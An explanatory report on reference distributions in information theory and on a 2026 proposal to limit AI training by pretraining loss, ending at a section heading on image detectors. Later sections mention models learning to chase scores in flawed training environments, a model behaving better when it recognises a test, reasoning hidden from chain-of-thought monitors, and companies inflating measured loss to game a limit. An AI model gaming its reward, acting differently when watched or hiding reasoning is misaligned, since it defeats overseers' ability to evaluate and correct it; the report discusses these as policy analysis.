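# How the choice of reference distribution shapes claims about model uncertainty and surprise

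## Surprise, entropy and divergence, and the comparison each one needs

A reference distribution is the probability distribution against which a score compares an outcome, an input or a whole model. Many of the numbers that AI researchers report for surprise, novelty, uncertainty and drift depend on one. An image classifier may flag a photograph as unfamiliar because a model of its training pictures gives the photograph a low probability. A company that trains a chatbot on human ratings may penalize it for drifting from an earlier version of itself. In 2026 OpenAI proposed limiting models by how well they predict the company's own code. Changing the reference distribution can change any of these numbers even when the model and the data stay the same.

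The mathematics comes from information theory, which the engineer Claude Shannon founded in 1948 to study the transmission of messages. This report mainly uses four quantities from that theory.

### Four quantities and a rainy town

Suppose it rains in a certain town on one day in ten, and a forecaster gives rain a probability of 1% every day. The *surprisal* of an outcome is minus the logarithm of the probability that a stated distribution gave to it:

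surprisal of x under P = −log P(x)

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. An outcome with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of one bit, and each halving of the probability adds another bit. *Six (and a half) intuitions for KL divergence*, a tutorial that follows an essay of the same name by Callum McDougall (2022), explains that surprisal uses a logarithm because a certain event should have no surprise, a less probable event should have more, and the surprises of independent events should add up. These requirements determine the formula except for the choice of unit.

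| | Frequency in the town (P) | Forecaster's probability (Q) | Surprisal under P | Surprisal under Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.10 | 0.01 | 3.32 bits | 6.64 bits |
| Dry | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.15 bits | 0.01 bits |

*Entropy* is the average surprisal of outcomes drawn from a distribution and scored by that same distribution:

H(P) = −Σ P(x) log P(x)

For the town this comes to 0.47 bits a day. *Cross-entropy* keeps the town's frequencies for the averaging but takes the surprisals from the forecaster's column, which gives 0.68 bits. (The loss that developers report when they train a language model is a cross-entropy, the model's average surprisal per token, or word fragment, on a chosen text.) The gap between the two figures, 0.21 bits, is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence:

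D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

The divergence is the average log ratio of the two distributions' probabilities, taken under the first distribution. Here it is 0.21 bits, so a clerk who records the town's weather in a code designed for the forecaster's probabilities wastes an average of 0.21 bits per day. A gambler who knows the true frequencies can increase the base-2 logarithm of the stake by the same average amount when betting with a bookmaker who sets odds by the forecast.

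KL divergence is not a distance, because it changes when the two distributions are swapped. In the original town, it rains about one day in ten and the forecaster gives rain a 1% chance, so the divergence is about 0.21 bits. If it instead rains one day in a hundred and the forecaster says 10%, the divergence is only 0.10 bits. The divergence is larger in the original town because rain is fairly frequent there even though the forecaster considers it very unlikely, while in the reversed case the forecaster gives both rain and dry weather at least a 10% chance.

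The difference between the two directions becomes extreme when a forecast probability is zero. If the forecaster had given rain no chance at all, the first wet day would have had infinite surprisal, and D(P‖Q) would be infinite however good the other forecasts were. D(Q‖P) would still be only 0.15 bits. In *Surprisal-Rényi Free Energy*, Matsumoto, Prada and colleagues (2026) therefore define each direction only where the second distribution covers the first, meaning that it gives some probability to everything the first does. They also illustrate how the direction affects a fitted model, using a single bell curve fitted to data that form two separate humps. Minimising D(data‖model) tends to stretch the curve over both humps and the gap between them, whereas minimising D(model‖data) can fit it to one hump and miss the other.

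### Which cases enter the average

The forecaster's 0.68 bits is an average over the whole year. Suppose that it rains on half of days in the wet season. Over those months the same forecaster, still announcing 1%, averages 3.3 bits. The score is almost five times as high because the *evaluation distribution* has changed. An evaluation distribution is the set of inputs or situations, with their frequencies, over which someone averages a score.

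Duersch and Catanach (2019), in *Generalizing Information to the Evolution of Rational Belief*, show that the choice of distribution to average over can reverse the sign of the result. They measured how far a handwritten-digit classifier's prediction for an image had moved from an even 10% on every digit. For one picture of a zero, the classifier put 95.2% on 0. They deliberately labeled the picture 3 and later corrected the label to 0. The KL divergence from the even split to the prediction was 3.02 bits under either label, because it averages the log ratio of the two distributions over the classifier's own probabilities, so the label doesn't affect it. They then averaged the same log ratio over their best-founded belief about the digit, which here meant the label. The result was −7.11 bits when the label was 3 and +3.25 bits when it was 0. The averaging distribution is easy to overlook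 in a KL divergence because it is also the first of the two distributions being compared.

Entropy also involves a comparison, even though it is computed from a single distribution. For a list of n possible outcomes, the KL divergence from the distribution to an even split over the list equals log n minus the entropy. In the digit example, log₂ 10 is 3.32 bits, so a divergence of 3.02 bits leaves an entropy of 0.30 bits. Calling this prediction confident because its entropy is low therefore means that it is far from an even split over the ten digits. The result depends on which outcomes someone chose to list. If the task were only to tell even digits from odd ones, the same prediction would have an entropy below 0.05 bits, because most of the remaining uncertainty was between 0 and 2, which are both even.

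### The cube factory

The problem is worse for a continuous quantity, because there is no list of outcomes to start from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* illustrates this with an example adapted from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. A factory makes cubes with sides between 0 and 1 foot. What is the probability that a cube's side is under half a foot?

Someone who knows nothing else might treat all side lengths as equally likely and give a probability of 1/2 that the side is under half a foot. But a cube with a side under half a foot has a face under a quarter of a square foot, so someone who treats all face areas as equally likely will answer 1/4. Treating all volumes as equally likely gives 1/8. The same small cube therefore has a surprisal of 1, 2 or 3 bits. More generally, if the k-th power of the side is uniform, the surprisal is k bits, for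 any positive k. The arithmetic is correct in each case, but the answers differ because the description of the factory doesn't include a reference distribution and each calculation uses a different one.

Entropy has the same problem. Shannon extended his formula to continuous quantities by replacing the sum with an integral, −∫ p(x) log p(x) dx, where p is a density, or probability per unit of length, and so depends on the unit. If the cubes' sides are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 foot, the density is 1 and the entropy is 0 bits. Measuring the same cubes in inches gives a density of 1/12 and an entropy of 3.58 bits, while measuring them in yards gives −1.58 bits, a negative amount of uncertainty. To see why, suppose we sort the cubes into bins by side length and compute the ordinary entropy of the bin numbers. Each time we halve the bin width, the entropy rises by about one bit,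 without limit. The integral formula leaves out this growing term, and what remains depends on the unit of length.

Converting feet to inches shifts every entropy by the same amount, which preserves comparisons between factories. Switching from side length to volume can reverse them. Suppose factory A makes cubes with uniformly distributed side lengths and factory B makes cubes with uniformly distributed volumes. Computed over side length, the entropy is 0 bits for A and −0.62 bits for B, so A's output looks more uncertain. Computed over volume, it is −1.30 bits for A and 0 bits for B, so B's does.

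The physicist Edwin Jaynes met this problem while defending the principle of maximum entropy, the rule that one should adopt the distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit what one knows. In an example from Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, a stray atom occupies one of n sites in a crystal. There the crystal itself supplies the list of outcomes, and the rule works. For a continuous quantity, Jaynes conceded, the result changes with the choice of parameter, and "a further principle is needed". His repair was to write the missing ingredient into the formula:

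H = −∫ p(x) log [p(x) / m(x)] dx

Here m is a reference measure that describes how densely the bins, or grid points, lie along the scale as the grid becomes finer. Changing from side to volume multiplies p and m by the same factor, which cancels, so H doesn't change. When m is a probability distribution, H is −D(p‖m). The odd figures for the two factories are therefore divergences, 1.30 bits for A from B and 0.62 bits for B from A. Computing the entropy over volume implicitly used factory B as the reference.

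Anyone who computes one of these scores therefore makes three choices, knowingly or not. The first is the reference distribution, which supplies the probabilities for the comparison. The second is the evaluation distribution, which determines which cases enter the average and how much weight each gets. The third is the units or grouping of outcomes, such as whether to measure a cube by side length or volume, or whether to count 0 and 2 as different answers. Changing the units doesn't affect a KL divergence between two fixed distributions, because the conversion factors cancel, though merging outcomes can shrink it. A density on its own does depend on the units, which matters for detectors that rank images by density.

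### Looking for a neutral reference

Jaynes's formula includes a reference but doesn't specify what it should be. The oldest proposal is the principle of indifference, named by the economist John Maynard Keynes, which assigns equal probabilities to alternatives when no known reason favours one over another. The standard objection is the cube factory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another objection, from physics. Physicists can count the ways of distributing particles among states by several rules, each of which applies indifference to a different subdivision of the possibilities. They needed experiments to establish that photons obey one of these rules, electrons obey another, and no known particle obeys the Maxwell–Boltzmann rule.

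Jaynes hoped to do better with symmetry. He started from the principle that two people with the same prior information should assign the same probabilities. Restating a problem without changing the information should therefore not change the answer, and sometimes only one distribution meets this requirement. For someone who does not know what units the cubes were measured in, that distribution has a density proportional to 1/L, where L is the side length. The density keeps its form for areas and volumes, so the three rival answers disappear. But its integral from 0 to 1 is infinite, so it gives no probabilities until someone sets a minimum size. The probability of a side under half a foot is 9/10 if the smallest cube has a side of 1/1024 of a foot, but it is back to 1/2 if the minimum is a quarter of a foot.

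Jaynes's main example was a puzzle by the nineteenth-century mathematician Joseph Bertrand, who asked for the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. Bertrand obtained 1/3, 1/2 and 1/4 by three ways of drawing the chord. Jaynes replied that the answer should not depend on the circle's orientation, size or position. The requirements for orientation and size rule out 1/3, and the requirement for position then selects 1/2. He threw long straws at a circle on the floor, and the chords matched his prediction.

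Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, draws the opposite lesson. What it means to move the circle depends on how the chord is selected, and Jaynes had assumed tossed straws. Under other ways of selecting chords, the same three symmetries also give 1/3 and 1/4. The straw experiment therefore confirmed Jaynes' answer only for that procedure. This looks decisive against the claim that symmetry alone determines a reference distribution, although symmetry is still useful for calculating one once the procedure is known.

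In 1979 the Spanish statistician José Bernardo proposed what he called reference priors. A prior is a distribution over an unknown quantity before the data come in. Bernardo's recipe picks the prior for which the data from many repetitions of an experiment would, on average, change beliefs the most. The change is measured by the KL divergence between beliefs before and after the data, which the literature on exploring agents calls Bayesian surprise. For a coin of unknown bias θ, tossed a fixed number of times, the recipe gives a density proportional to 1/√(θ(1−θ)), which is highest near 0 and 1. The chance that θ lies below 1/4 is then 1/3, compared with 1/4 under a uniform prior. Unlike the principle of indifference, the recipe gives the same answer when the problem is restated in terms of odds. But if the experimenter instead tosses until the first head appears, the density becomes proportional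 to 1/(θ√(1−θ)), whose total is infinite, even though the coin and everyone's ignorance of it are the same. Bernardo's prior is therefore neutral only relative to an experiment that someone has to choose.

### A prior over all programs

The most ambitious candidate applies to any sequence of data, not just the results of a particular experiment. Ray Solomonoff, a founder of algorithmic information theory, proposed in the 1960s to predict a sequence by considering every computer program that could have produced it. Each program is weighted by 2^(−L), where L is its length in bits, so short programs get most of the weight. A program's length depends on the language it is written in, or more exactly on the choice of universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program.

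One machine can imitate another using a translator program of fixed length, so changing the machine changes the length of every shortest program by at most a constant. The number of errors in predicting a computable sequence of 0s and 1s also changes by at most a constant, but the constant can be arbitrarily large. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, point out that on a machine with no programs of m bits or fewer, there is no guarantee of fewer than m errors.

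Leike and Hutter's main results concern how an agent acts, specifically AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, which uses the universal prior to choose the actions with the highest expected reward. They found no comparable theorem for AIXI, and they constructed machines that make it act badly. Their "dogmatic prior" takes any computable policy, however foolish, and gives extra weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever after the first departure. While the agent complies, its belief in this environment never falls, because the environment and the ordinary mixture predict identical observations. With a parameter ε of 1/1000, that belief stays at 99.9%, and a departure can be worth at most about a thousandth of the maximum reward. The agent therefore complies whenever the policy's expected reward is higher than that.

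A machine rigged this way can still be close to an ordinary one. By Leike and Hutter's bounds, running the ordinary machine on the rigged one takes at most 10 extra bits when ε is 1/1000. The number of extra bits needed in the other direction depends mainly on the length of the policy's description, which is short for a policy like "do nothing".

The same freedom to choose the machine undermines a measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Hutter proposed. The measure averages an agent's reward over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior, so the prior serves as the evaluation distribution. Leike and Hutter prove that under some machines AIXI scores close to zero while other policies score nearly 1, and that any computable policy scores close to the maximum under some machine.

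Leike and Hutter describe Markus Müller's attempt to find a natural universal machine. He let universal machines simulate one another at random and looked for a stable long-run distribution over them, but none exists. Requiring a short translator to and from some standard machine doesn't solve the problem, because the standard machine must still be chosen.

A poor reference matters less for predicting than for acting. A predictor sees the next outcome whatever it believed beforehand, and its errors reduce the prior's influence. But an agent with a bad prior may avoid the observations that would correct it. Leike and Hutter note that extra exploration eases the problem but requires actions that the agent expects to be harmful or dangerous.

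Norton (2006) argues in *Ignorance and Indifference* that no probability distribution can represent complete ignorance, because a wholly ignorant person should believe an outcome to the same degree as each of its parts, and probabilities cannot express this. On this view, every reference distribution contains some information, so surprisal cannot be calculated from a state of no information.

### The reference class problem

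Knowing the frequencies does not remove the difficulty either, because a single event belongs to many classes and its probability can vary with the class. This is called the reference class problem. In the rainy town, it rains on 1/10 of all days in the year and on 1/2 of wet-season days, and the fraction may be different for wet-season days that follow a dry week. If tomorrow falls in the wet season, rain tomorrow has a surprisal of 3.3 bits against all days of the year and 1 bit against wet-season days.

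Philosophers have usually treated the reference class problem as an objection to frequentism, which defines a probability as a frequency within a class. Alan Hájek's *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) argues that the rival accounts have their own versions of it. These include the classical and logical accounts, the propensity account, which treats probability as a physical tendency, and the subjectivist account, which treats it as a degree of belief. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) explains that even someone who simply believes rain to be 30% likely faces the choice among classes once they ask which objective facts ought to constrain that belief.

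*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can efficiently minimise the problem when a system assigns probabilities to many individuals together, but concedes that they cannot solve it for one individual. In AI, this limit matters most when a score has to support a decision about a single input.

### When the question supplies the reference

This doesn't make surprisal arbitrary, because a reference doesn't need to be neutral if the question already determines it. To find out how many bits its present code wastes, a telephone company must compare its traffic with the distribution its engineers designed the code for. If the cube factory's saw cuts edges to a uniformly random length, then 1/2 is correct, and the other two answers assume different distributions. According to Drory, the philosopher Louis Marinoff took the corresponding view of Bertrand's puzzle,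 that "at random" was vague and each precise version has one answer.

Drory acknowledges that it is still disputed whether this resolves the puzzle or replaces it with easier ones. Someone who has no idea how the chord was drawn isn't helped by learning that three other questions have answers. This objection is weaker for measurements of AI systems, because the person computing a score usually has a purpose that can narrow the choice of reference distribution. A farmer who must decide this week whether to harvest has a reason to prefer wet-season frequencies to annual ones.

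The question can constrain the choice of reference only if someone writes it down before seeing the cube. A reference that is uniform over the k-th power of the side length gives the small cube k bits of surprisal, so an analyst who picks the question afterward can report any positive surprisal.

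## OpenAI's proposal to limit models by how well they predict its code

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow the pace of development together. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) points out that he left open how to measure that pace. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposed measuring it by having companies track their models' log-perplexity. In the same piece, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he published OpenAI's figures going back to GPT-3.5. Companies normally keep such figures secret. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*, reported that the proposal came while a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and a report on AI speeding up AI research were alarming many in the industry.

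Log-perplexity is another name for pretraining loss, the average surprisal per token. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) illustrates the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". An evaluator gives the model the first three words, looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and takes the negative natural logarithm of that probability. Repeating this for every token and averaging the results gives the loss in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

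OpenAI computed the loss of base models, which have been pretrained on text but not trained further, on a fixed set of code from its own codebase that it had held out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A loss of 0.91 means that GPT-4 gave the correct next token a geometric mean probability of about 40%. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, reached 0.761 and an unreleased model reached 0.732, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

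Pachocki associated a loss of about 0.76 with groundbreaking results in mathematics. He expected further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but did not know which ones. In the proposal's central paragraph, quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), OpenAI asks for "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", which developers would commit not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. Pachocki's example of a milestone was a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other models read the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

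Loss is attractive for this purpose because it covers a wide range of skills in one number and doesn't hit a ceiling, as a benchmark does once models answer every question correctly. A company can compute it before reinforcement learning, the later training stage that rewards a model for good answers and actions. A fall in loss may also be an early sign of an ability that nobody has written a test for yet.

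### The bend in OpenAI's curve

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fits two joined straight lines to the data, leaving out the unreleased model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that other ways of fitting the trend give ratios between about 4 and 10. Starting from GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761, the loss would reach a limit of 0.70, for example, in about five months at the later pace and in nearly three years at the earlier one.

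Switching from nats to bits doesn't affect METR's ratio, because it multiplies every loss by 1.44, which cancels when we compare the two slopes. Subtracting the same constant from every loss doesn't affect the ratio either, because both slopes stay the same. A change that affects only some of the models could change the ratio.

The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve was an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but considers it possible, and adds that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data. A small sample makes the level of the loss unreliable, because the chosen files may be unusually easy or hard to predict. It affects comparisons between models less, because every model is tested on the same files. A false bend would appear only if something favoured the 2026 models in particular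 or hid progress among the earlier ones.

### Tokens and bytes

The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens before a model reads it, could do the second of these. Suppose a model's surprisal over a whole file totals 900 nats. If the tokenizer cuts the file into 1,000 tokens, the loss is 0.90 nats per token. If another tokenizer cuts it into 900 tokens and the total stays the same, the loss is 1.00. The model predicts the file equally well in both cases, because it gives the whole file the same probability, but the 0.10 difference in loss is larger than the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

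GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used a tokenizer called cl100k. For GPT-4o, OpenAI switched to o200k, which has about twice as many distinct tokens. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for the switch, and it is still unclear whether it does.

A larger vocabulary usually cuts a text into fewer tokens, which raises the loss per token, so an uncorrected chart probably makes the later models look worse relative to GPT-4 than they were. Suppose o200k produces 3% fewer tokens on OpenAI's code. GPT-4o's reported loss of 0.904 would then be about 0.877 per token of the older vocabulary, and part of the apparent standstill after GPT-4 would be progress. Spreading this correction over roughly the three years before February 2026 would raise the early slope from 0.022 to about 0.03 a year and lower METR's ratio to about 5. The bend would be milder, but this particular change of tokenizer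 could not account for all of it.

Dividing the total surprisal in bits by the file's length in bytes fixes this, because the result doesn't depend on the number of tokens. If the file in the example is 4,000 bytes long, its 900 nats are 1,298 bits, and both tokenizers give 0.32 bits per byte.

Davidmanheim raised the same problem for comparisons between companies. Anthropic's tokenizer uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers its models' loss per token, so an unadjusted comparison would put Anthropic's models closer to any fixed limit. Several OpenAI employees replied that adjusting for this was not hard, which seems right, and that they were not yet making a specific proposal.

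### The choice of text

No such conversion exists when the text changes. In *Paloma*, Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) had criticised the common practice of reporting perplexity on one undivided body of held-out text, which mixes many kinds of language. A model may predict some of them well and others badly. Their benchmark instead measured how well models fit each of 546 domains of English and code.

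The mix can decide which of two models looks better. Suppose model A has a loss of 0.70 on code and 2.10 on news articles, while model B has 0.80 on code and 1.90 on news. A is ahead by 0.10 on code alone, but B is ahead on an even mix of the two, with an average loss of 1.35 to A's 1.40.

Ord made the related complaint that OpenAI's chart may exaggerate how much models have improved overall, because it measures them on code, which developers have emphasized more in recent models. Ivanov tested how much the choice of text matters in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. He computed log-perplexity on web text, code and a miscellaneous mix for the base models of 19 open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download, and adjusted for their different tokenizers. All the text dated from after the models' training data ended. The three measurements correlated strongly,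 and his main result, which concerns later training, hardly changed with the choice of text.

This weakens Ord's complaint but doesn't refute it. Each of Ivanov's mixes combined three datasets, and individual datasets did not always agree as closely. OpenAI's set is closer to a single dataset because it all comes from one company's codebase. Ivanov also compared models from many developers, so his result doesn't rule out that one company's shift towards code bent its own curve.

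The loss also depends on the age of OpenAI's set and on who or what wrote its code, and both are unclear. Old code has had more time to be copied into training data, and a low loss can mean that a model has memorised the text. Recent code may include files that OpenAI's own models wrote. A later model from the same family would probably predict those files easily, so the loss could fall faster than it would on code written by people. A set that OpenAI fixed in 2022 would contain almost no such files. OpenAI could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing the date of the set and separate losses for human-written and model-written files.

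There is still a good case for using a company's private code. Other developers are unlikely to have trained on it, and predicting the work of AI engineers is close to the ability that would let AI systems take over AI research. But Pachocki also suggests that perplexity could become a shared benchmark for general intelligence, and a test set drawn from one company's codebase is narrow for that purpose.

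### How far the loss can fall

Even a forecaster who knew the true frequency of rain in the rainy town would average at least 0.47 bits of surprisal a day, the entropy of the weather there. OpenAI's code also has a minimum average surprisal, though nobody knows how high it is, because engineers choose names, comments and designs that nobody could predict with certainty from the preceding text.

If the floor is 0, a fall from 0.90 to 0.75 removes a sixth of the removable loss. If the floor is 0.60, the same fall removes half of the 0.30 that could be removed. If the floor is 0.70, it removes three quarters of the removable loss, and most of Pachocki's window from 0.68 to 0.70 is out of reach. The unreleased model scored 0.732, so the floor is probably no higher than about 0.73, but the score doesn't show how far below that it is.

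Pachocki lists four difficulties with his proposal: the unknown floor, comparing different companies, connecting the loss to tests that people can act on, and allowing for progress outside pretraining. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) are not very worried about the floor in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, written for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. They think the floor matters for deciding when to slow down, and that companies should slow down already.

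That is a reasonable answer for a first limit just below today's loss. It helps less with the successive limits that Pachocki hopes will follow, because someone has to choose the gaps between them. A step from 0.75 to 0.69 removes 8% of the removable loss if the floor is 0, but 40% if the floor is 0.60. Even if people knew the floor, they wouldn't know from that what a model can do at a given loss. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale.

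### Anthropic's curve

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which gave the losses of Anthropic's own models. Claude 1, from March 2023, had a loss of 0.313. Mythos Preview, from April 2026, had a loss of 0.250, and Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released, reached 0.237. An unreleased model from November reached 0.225.

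Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's warning that readers can compare the shapes of the two companies' curves but not their heights, because each company uses its own data and units. Comparing heights leads to absurd conclusions, since Claude 1 came out in the same month as GPT-4 with about a third of its loss. A shared limit of 0.70 would have stopped Anthropic in 2023, before OpenAI came near it. The tokenizers alone are unlikely to explain the gap, since Anthropic's would have to split the same text into almost three times as many tokens.

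Comparing shapes is safer, but the shape depends on which models one includes. Anthropic's loss fell by an average of about 0.020 a year between Claude 1 and Mythos Preview. It then fell by 0.007 in the five months from Mythos Preview to Opus 5.5, a September model with a loss of 0.243. That is about 0.017 a year, slightly slower than before. If the endpoint is instead the unreleased November model, the loss fell by 0.025 in seven months, about twice the earlier pace. Part of that increase may come from mixing two kinds of date, because dating a model by internal use places it earlier on the chart than dating it by public release. METR avoided this problem in its fit to OpenAI's data by excluding the unreleased model.

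In an update to its analysis, METR concluded that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. According to Techkoll, METR thinks part of the difference may come from the earlier years, when OpenAI's loss was fairly flat while Anthropic's kept falling.

This is consistent with delayed scaling, in which OpenAI put off building stronger base models for most of the period after GPT-4 and then caught up in 2026. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-5.2 had a similar loss to GPT-4, which was almost three years older, and that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from later training. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model with a loss of 0.876. On a straight line from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, loss falls by about 0.041 a year. That is nearly double METR's early slope but only about a quarter of the late one, so the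 long-run trend may be much less steep than the recent one.

Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training compute, and such a chart would test this explanation. If OpenAI simply resumed scaling, the newest models should continue the older models' curve. If they fall well below it, OpenAI has found better methods or better data. Anthropic's experience points towards better methods. Kaplan says that better algorithms account for most of the recent progress, and his colleague Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train.

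That number is also the threshold for many duties of AI developers under California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Kaplan therefore agrees with Pachocki that loss is a better guide to a model's capabilities than the computation spent on training it.

### Gains that loss misses

Kaplan's main objection to using loss as a limit would remain even with an ideal text and a perfect correction for tokenizers. Loss describes the base model, and a company can improve a model enormously after pretraining. To show this he used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines results from many benchmarks. 机器之心 gives these figures from his charts:

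| Model | Loss, on its own company's scale | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

From GPT-4o to o3 the score rose by 22 points while the loss barely moved. The difference came from reinforcement learning on a large scale. A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. The three Sonnet models show the same pattern within Anthropic. (The capability scores of the two companies are not strictly comparable either, since Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the public one.)

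Ivanov estimated the size of this effect across the open-weight models in his test, which were released between January 2025 and July 2026. He fitted a linear formula that predicts a model's capability index from its release date and its base model's loss. At a fixed loss, the index rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so progress at fixed loss was 52% as fast, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% to 75%.

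If the result carries over to the leading companies, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov stresses that it may not. Companies under a limit would put more effort into later training, which could make the slowdown smaller.

Kaplan also doubts that this shift would be safe. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a flaw in one of them can teach a model to pursue a high score instead of doing the task. A limit on pretraining would encourage companies to train weaker base models harder in such environments. As support, he cites an automated audit in which lower scores mean less misaligned behaviour. Four recent Claude models, ordered from the smallest base model to the largest, scored 3.19, 3.10, 2.79 and 2.67.

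Kaplan calls this preliminary, and it is weak evidence. The largest model was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, which may have improved its behaviour during the audit. Stronger base models can also do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so a monitor cannot read it. Kaplan acknowledges this risk, but it worries OpenAI more.

### Why the capability indices did not bend

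METR found no comparable bend in either the Epoch Capabilities Index or its own index around February 2026. The two kinds of measurement may use different scales, and *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that neither has a natural one. It compares log-loss to human reaction time, which is related to intelligence but not linearly, and the Epoch index to IQ, where modelling assumptions determine how much difference a point represents.

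This is a good reason not to read a sevenfold change in loss as a sevenfold change in intelligence. But it doesn't explain why one curve bends and the other doesn't. If capability C depended smoothly on loss L and on nothing else, the chain rule would give

dC/dt = f′(L) × dL/dt

where f is the function that turns loss into capability. At the moment of the bend L has hardly changed, so f′(L) is almost the same just before and just after. A sevenfold jump in the speed of the loss would therefore produce a sevenfold jump in the speed of capability, whatever the shape of the curve that connects them. So either the bend in loss is partly an artefact, or capability depends on something else as well.

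Later training is the obvious candidate, and it can hide a bend. Suppose falling loss supplied a tenth of the yearly growth in capability before 2026 and later training supplied the rest. If the contribution from falling loss then rose sevenfold, capability would grow only 60% faster. A change of that size could be hard to see with only a few scattered models.

A METR research note of 5 December by Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich offers a more specific explanation. As Techkoll describes it, models differ in how effectively they use additional output tokens, such as by reasoning at length before answering. Benchmarks in both indices let models use output tokens flexibly, so a model that gets better at using them can score higher while its base model's loss, which does not measure this skill, stays nearly the same. OpenAI reports that chain-of-thought reasoning does not reduce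 a model's perplexity. If OpenAI's progress before 2026 came more from longer reasoning and its progress in 2026 more from better base models, the trend in loss could change while the trends in the indices did not.

The explanation fits the jump from GPT-4o to o1, since the two models had the same loss. The note presents it only as a possibility, and METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its research reports. One could test the explanation by giving all the models the same small limit on output tokens and checking whether a bend then appears in their benchmark scores.

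### Raising the loss on purpose

Companies normally want their models to score well, but a limit on loss would give them a reason to make the base model look worse, which can be very easy. Larsen and colleagues describe a model that never outputs the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, yet its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z, because it gives that letter zero probability.

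A less noticeable trick would be to reserve a tenth of the probability at every step for a token that never occurs. This would add −ln 0.9, or about 0.105 nats, to the loss on every token, raising a model's measured loss from 0.70 to more than 0.80 nats per token. Blocking the extra token would immediately restore the original model.

Auditors with access to the model would catch that. Kaplan is concerned about changes that have plausible technical reasons. A developer could alter how the learning rate falls at the end of training, add a second training objective, or stop training the model to predict the next token. It could also let the format of the evaluation text diverge from that of the training data. Any of these might raise the measured loss without harming the finished model. Customers don't pay for low pretraining loss, so the company would lose little. To make a model look worse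 on a broad capability index, however, the company would have to sell a worse product or deliberately misreport its results. Larsen and colleagues likewise think it may be unclear what counts as gaming when a company changes its tokenizer or training objective.

Kaplan would therefore keep loss as an early warning and track it alongside capability indices after training, tests of whether models can escape monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would test the unreleased models. Larsen and colleagues are more favourable to the original proposal. They would prefer other ways of slowing down, partly because companies could keep discovering better algorithms under the limit and use them all at once if it were lifted. But they expect people would notice the worst gaming of the rule and could then amend it, and they think even the simple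 version would be better than nothing.

They also think a third party could fairly easily build a shared dataset for evaluating all the leading companies. This dataset could address most of the objections to OpenAI's choice of text. The third party could collect writing and code produced after the models' training cutoffs, as Ivanov did, verify that people wrote it, and report the loss for each domain in bits per byte. When the text grew old, the third party could replace it and run the earlier base models on the new text to keep the curve continuous. The companies would have to let the third party test their base models without seeing the text, and they would need to agree on who the third party should be. Larsen and colleagues note that Pachocki's post doesn't specify an adjudicator.

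## Image detectors that rate unfamiliar pictures as familiar

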